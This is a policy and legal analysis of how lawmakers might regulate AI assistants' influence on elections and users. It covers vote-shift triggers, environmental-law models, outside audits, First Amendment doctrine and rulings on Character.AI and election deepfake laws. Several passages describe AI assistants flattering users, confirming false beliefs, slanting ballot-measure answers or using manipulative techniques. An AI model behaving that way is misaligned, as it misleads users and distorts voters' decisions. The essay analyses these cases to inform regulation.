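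An assistant that tells every user that their party is right could escape the trigger. If it moves 2% of users one way and 2% the other, the net effect is zero, even though the two camps have moved further apart. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this belief reinforcement and list it among seven ways AI could damage democratic institutions. The trigger would also miss effects in small places. If 200 people in a town ask the assistant about a local measure and the margin among them moves by 4 votes per 100 people, the total shift is 8 votes, which can decide a contest that is within that margin.

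Finally, the result depends on which discounts the regulator allows. If only one user in ten asks about the measure, the estimate falls from 400,000 votes to 40,000, still above the limit. If the company may also adjust for opposing messages and for persuasion that fades over time, the estimate falls to 8,000, and the duty to act no longer applies.

Maldonado would probably object that such a trigger makes frontier laws the catch-all she fears. Legislators could respond by putting the trigger in a separate chapter with lighter duties. They can only partly address the measurement problems, by limiting what happens when a company meets the trigger. A company that has to publish a test and explain it loses fairly little if the test was wrong, but if the company had to withdraw its assistant, a mistake could deprive millions of people of accurate information just before an election.

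### Environmental law as a model

Environmental regulators have long dealt with harms that nobody can trace to a single act. One car's exhaust has no measurable effect on a city's health, and a woman with asthma can't prove whose car made her ill. Regulators can still limit the amount of a pollutant in the air and require every carmaker to reduce emissions.

Smuha argues that lawmakers should similarly treat AI's effects on democracy as a matter for society, not only for individuals who are willing to sue. Some affected people do not want to sue. She describes an "egocentrism problem", in which someone accepts a practice because it benefits him, although other people bear part of the harm. One example is a voter who likes his slanted AI assistant.

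She proposes three devices from EU environmental law, which would work roughly like this in the ballot example:

- *Impact assessment.* Before offering the assistant to voters, the company publishes an assessment of its effects on elections and invites comments. Both campaigns can point out arguments that the company's tests have left out.
- *Public monitoring.* An agency modelled on the European Environment Agency regularly puts the same questions about the measure to every major assistant and publishes what it finds.
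- *Public rights.* Anyone can request information, or challenge a decision that officials made without a proper assessment, without having to show a personal injury. A voter who has never opened the assistant has the same rights as one who uses it daily.

Smuha designed these mechanisms mainly for public authorities that use AI. She suggests exploring whether the rights should extend to private services that have become part of the public sphere, such as social media platforms. An AI assistant that 10 million voters consult about a ballot measure would be a good candidate for that extension.

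Measurement is again the main difficulty, because public opinion has no natural, unpolluted state to compare with. Soot in the air is easier to deal with, since scientists can measure it and almost everyone agrees that less of it is better. Smuha accepts that harms to society are less tangible than an oil spill, but replies that one can divide even an abstract interest into measurable parts, as existing rule-of-law indexes do.

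Her reply works for a particular ballot measure, where an agency can record which arguments each assistant mentions, in what order and how often. It works less well for the general quality of public debate. The analogy also partly fails because two assistants slanted in opposite directions partly cancel out, instead of adding up like smoke from two factories. An agency that looked only at the total effect on voters might find nothing wrong, so it would have to test each assistant separately.

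An American version would also need different public rights. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury of their own. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental case, the Supreme Court held that this requirement applies even where Congress has given everyone a right to sue. State courts can set their own rules, and a right to complain to an agency would not require such an injury. The EU AI Act now lets anyone complain to the authorities that supervise AI products, a right missing from the 2021 draft that Smuha criticised.

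### Outside audits and access to usage data

Belli co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, and his proposal in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) draws on what happened at social media companies. He recalls that several of them gave researchers access to data and later withdrew it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising in 2021. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to monitor Facebook and Instagram.

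Chatbots are even harder to study than social media, because only the user and the company see a conversation, whereas researchers can at least collect public posts. Belli also points out that SB 53 and the EU AI Act rely mainly on companies to choose their own tests and define harmful behaviour. He would prefer something closer to EU food law, which defines what is safe, requires businesses to document their procedures, and has public authorities inspect them and take samples.

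A defamation case shows how little an outsider can find out. Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, is suing Google, alleging that its AI told users he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), he alleges that false statements reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's AI. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to disbelieve the AI about everything except this number. The judge let the case proceed in July 2026, under a rule that requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable. Google may have the real number in its records.

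An auditor could get these numbers without reading anyone's conversations. She would write a classifier, the company would run it on its records, and she would receive only the totals. For the ballot example, she could count how many people asked about the measure and what share of the answers favoured each side. For the flattery example, she could compare how often the old and new versions confirmed users' false beliefs. To check that the company had searched all its records, she could hold a few hundred conversations through ordinary accounts, include the same odd phrase in each, and later ask how often it occurred.

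The obvious objection is privacy, which Belli considers a greater problem for chatbots than for social media because people tell chatbots their secrets directly. Disclosing totals is much safer than disclosing transcripts, provided that the company withholds very small totals. If only one person in a village asked about suicide, even a count could expose that person. Some companies delete conversations quickly to protect privacy, and they would have to calculate the totals first.

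Audits also need a standard for how much slant is acceptable. An auditor who found that 70% of an assistant's answers favoured one side of a ballot measure could publish the figure, but no law sets a limit. Publicity might still help, since a company that has to publish its slant has a reason to reduce it.

### How courts classify speech

American courts apply different tests to different kinds of speech, and the two examples involve at least three.

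*Commercial speech* is mainly advertising and other offers to sell something. A state can ban false or misleading commercial speech and can generally require factual disclosures, such as a list of ingredients. A company's claim that its assistant is politically neutral is commercial speech, so a state can punish the company if the claim is false.

*Political speech* gets the strongest protection. A state that restricts it because of its content must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, a test known as strict scrutiny. Companies have this protection too. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on corporate spending to influence ballot measures. So a company that openly built an assistant to argue against a ballot measure would have strong protection.

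*Product design* is easier to regulate, as long as the defect isn't in the ideas. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article from the free speech group FIRE, illustrates this with a case about a mushroom guide. In 1988, two people ate mushrooms that the guide had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas. Courts have also rejected similar claims that Dungeons & Dragons and video games led to deaths.

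FIRE thinks the same reasoning protects most information that chatbots provide. It warns that if companies were liable for every harmful answer, they would block whole subjects, because they can't review each sentence as a newspaper can. People would lose useful answers about symptoms, household chemicals and leaking roofs.

The flattery example looks a lot like the mushroom case if a user sues over the sentence that told her to stop her medicine. But she could challenge the training process that rewarded the assistant for agreeing with people. Unlike the publisher, which printed the same words for every reader, a model trained to please will tell two users opposite things. OpenAI told the public in 2025 that its model's flattery was an accident, and a company that has said this would find it awkward to call flattery its protected message. A court might still decide that the harm came from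 the words, however the model learned to produce them.

### The ruling on Character.AI

The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. She blamed his conversations with one of its chatbots. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

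According to the National Constitution Center, Garcia argued that words are speech only if a human intended to express something through them. Both sides discussed a precedent about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged people to hear him talk. The appeals court doubted that a cat had free speech rights.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The title of the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), overstates the ruling, because she left that question open. She also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

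That right could matter more to future cases than whether a machine can speak, because a voter has an interest in hearing arguments about a ballot measure even if no human wrote them. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The same dispute has come up in the lawsuits against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting.

Starbuck's case against Google has a stronger legal basis, because defamation law has long allowed people to sue over damaging falsehoods about themselves. The ballot example contains no falsehood, so it isn't defamation.

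### Election deepfake laws

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video, usually made with AI. States have lost most of the early challenges to their laws on election deepfakes, even though deepfakes should be easier to regulate than one-sided answers, since they often show people doing things they never did.

Hawaii's Act 191 comes closest to the trigger drafted above. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes its ban on recklessly distributing deceptive media despite the risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters". The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged the act. In January 2026, a federal judge found that the act discriminated by content and speaker, and permanently barred the state from enforcing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court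 Says* (2026).

The judge accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, as the think tank AEI notes, but held that the act was not narrow enough. She objected that it relied on officials' view of the risk instead of requiring actual harm. In a passage quoted by Fox News, she warned that this could lead to enforcement "that discriminates based on viewpoint".

Measuring the effect in a randomised test would meet part of her objection, because it would leave less to an official's opinion. The rest would remain, because changing how people vote is the purpose of political speech. A law that restricts an answer *because* it changes votes therefore restricts the speech the First Amendment protects most.

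California lost twice in court in August 2025. One ruling concerned AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes. The judge held that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability, overrode it, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). Legal Newsline reports that he did not decide the free speech question and that the ruling covered only the platforms X and Rumble.

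Later that month, the same judge struck down AB 2839, which let people sue over deceptive AI-generated election content. He agreed that deepfakes arguably pose serious risks (The Washington Times, 2025) but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect elections. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) adds that he objected to both the ban and the labels satirists had to put on their work.

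In September 2026, a federal judge in Montana temporarily blocked a law against deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election. The case involved mailers that showed candidates with pride flags (Yellowstone Public Radio, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, 2026). The order protects only the former legislator and the political committee who sued, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. X is challenging Minnesota's election deepfake law, but the state argues that X has not shown a credible threat of prosecution (Rothauser, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*, 2026).

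Another Minnesota law has done better in court so far. It bans AI tools that turn real people's photographs into sexual images, with penalties of up to $500,000. A judge refused to suspend it while xAI's free speech challenge continues, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. She relied partly on xAI's delay in suing, so the ruling is only limited evidence that laws on what a product can do are legally safer than laws on political content.

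Laws that only require reports can also be challenged under the First Amendment. In two 2024 cases, the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state's reporting requirements for online companies probably violated it. One law made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other made online services assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful material. An AI company could use these rulings to challenge a requirement to publish an impact assessment, or the trigger's requirement to explain its results. Its strongest case would be against any requirement to give an opinion on which political answers are harmful, whereas a requirement to hand over counts would be easier to defend.

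### Can a state regulate manipulation without judging opinions?

A government that can define manipulation might apply the word to opinions it dislikes. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, warns that if chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of a rule requiring chatbots to recognise only two genders. China's rules on emotional chatbots already restrict both manipulation and political content.

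This can become a problem even when officials act in good faith. Most state attorneys general are elected and may have campaigned for or against the ballot measure. If one of them thinks an argument is nonsense, he will consider an answer balanced without it, while his opponents will consider that answer slanted.

Supporters of regulation reply that a rule can target techniques instead of opinions. An investigator can recognise a false deadline or feigned distress without knowing which side the chatbot supports. El-Sayed and colleagues take this approach when they recommend training classifiers to detect manipulative techniques. A disclosure rule can also be neutral if it requires operators to tell users when a campaign has paid to make the assistant favour one side, whichever side that is.

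The reply is persuasive for clear-cut techniques but less so for appeals to fear, because the investigator must decide whether the danger is real. Disclosure has limits too. Hawaii's act exempted deepfakes with a clear disclaimer, and California let satirists publish labelled ones, but neither law survived in court. A requirement to disclose who paid for an answer is more likely to survive, because it resembles campaign advertising rules, and in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements even as it struck down limits on corporate political spending.

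If a slant emerges from training, though, there may be no forbidden technique and no payment to disclose, so someone has to compare the assistant's answers with a standard of balance. The state can avoid choosing that standard by giving several outside groups access to the same totals. Supporters and opponents of the measure could then each publish an analysis, and voters could see where they disagreed.

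### The two examples under each proposal

| Proposal | Ballot example | Flattery example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep frontier laws to catastrophe | Needs a new election law, which courts may strike down | Consumer law can apply, but usually after users have suffered harm |
| Add a trigger based on reach and effect | Exceeds the limit, but courts would probably reject a ban on the answers | Exceeds the limit, if the company compares versions on enough users |
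| Borrow from environmental law | The public can comment and complain, but there is no agreed limit on slant | The company would have to assess the update before release |
| Require audits and data access | Can reveal the slant, but does not require the company to correct it | Can reveal the increase, but needs another law to make the company act |

Audits would do more if combined with consumer law. If the company had advertised its assistant as politically neutral, an auditor's totals could show that the claim was false. For the flattering update, the totals could show an attorney general how much more often the assistant confirmed users' false beliefs.
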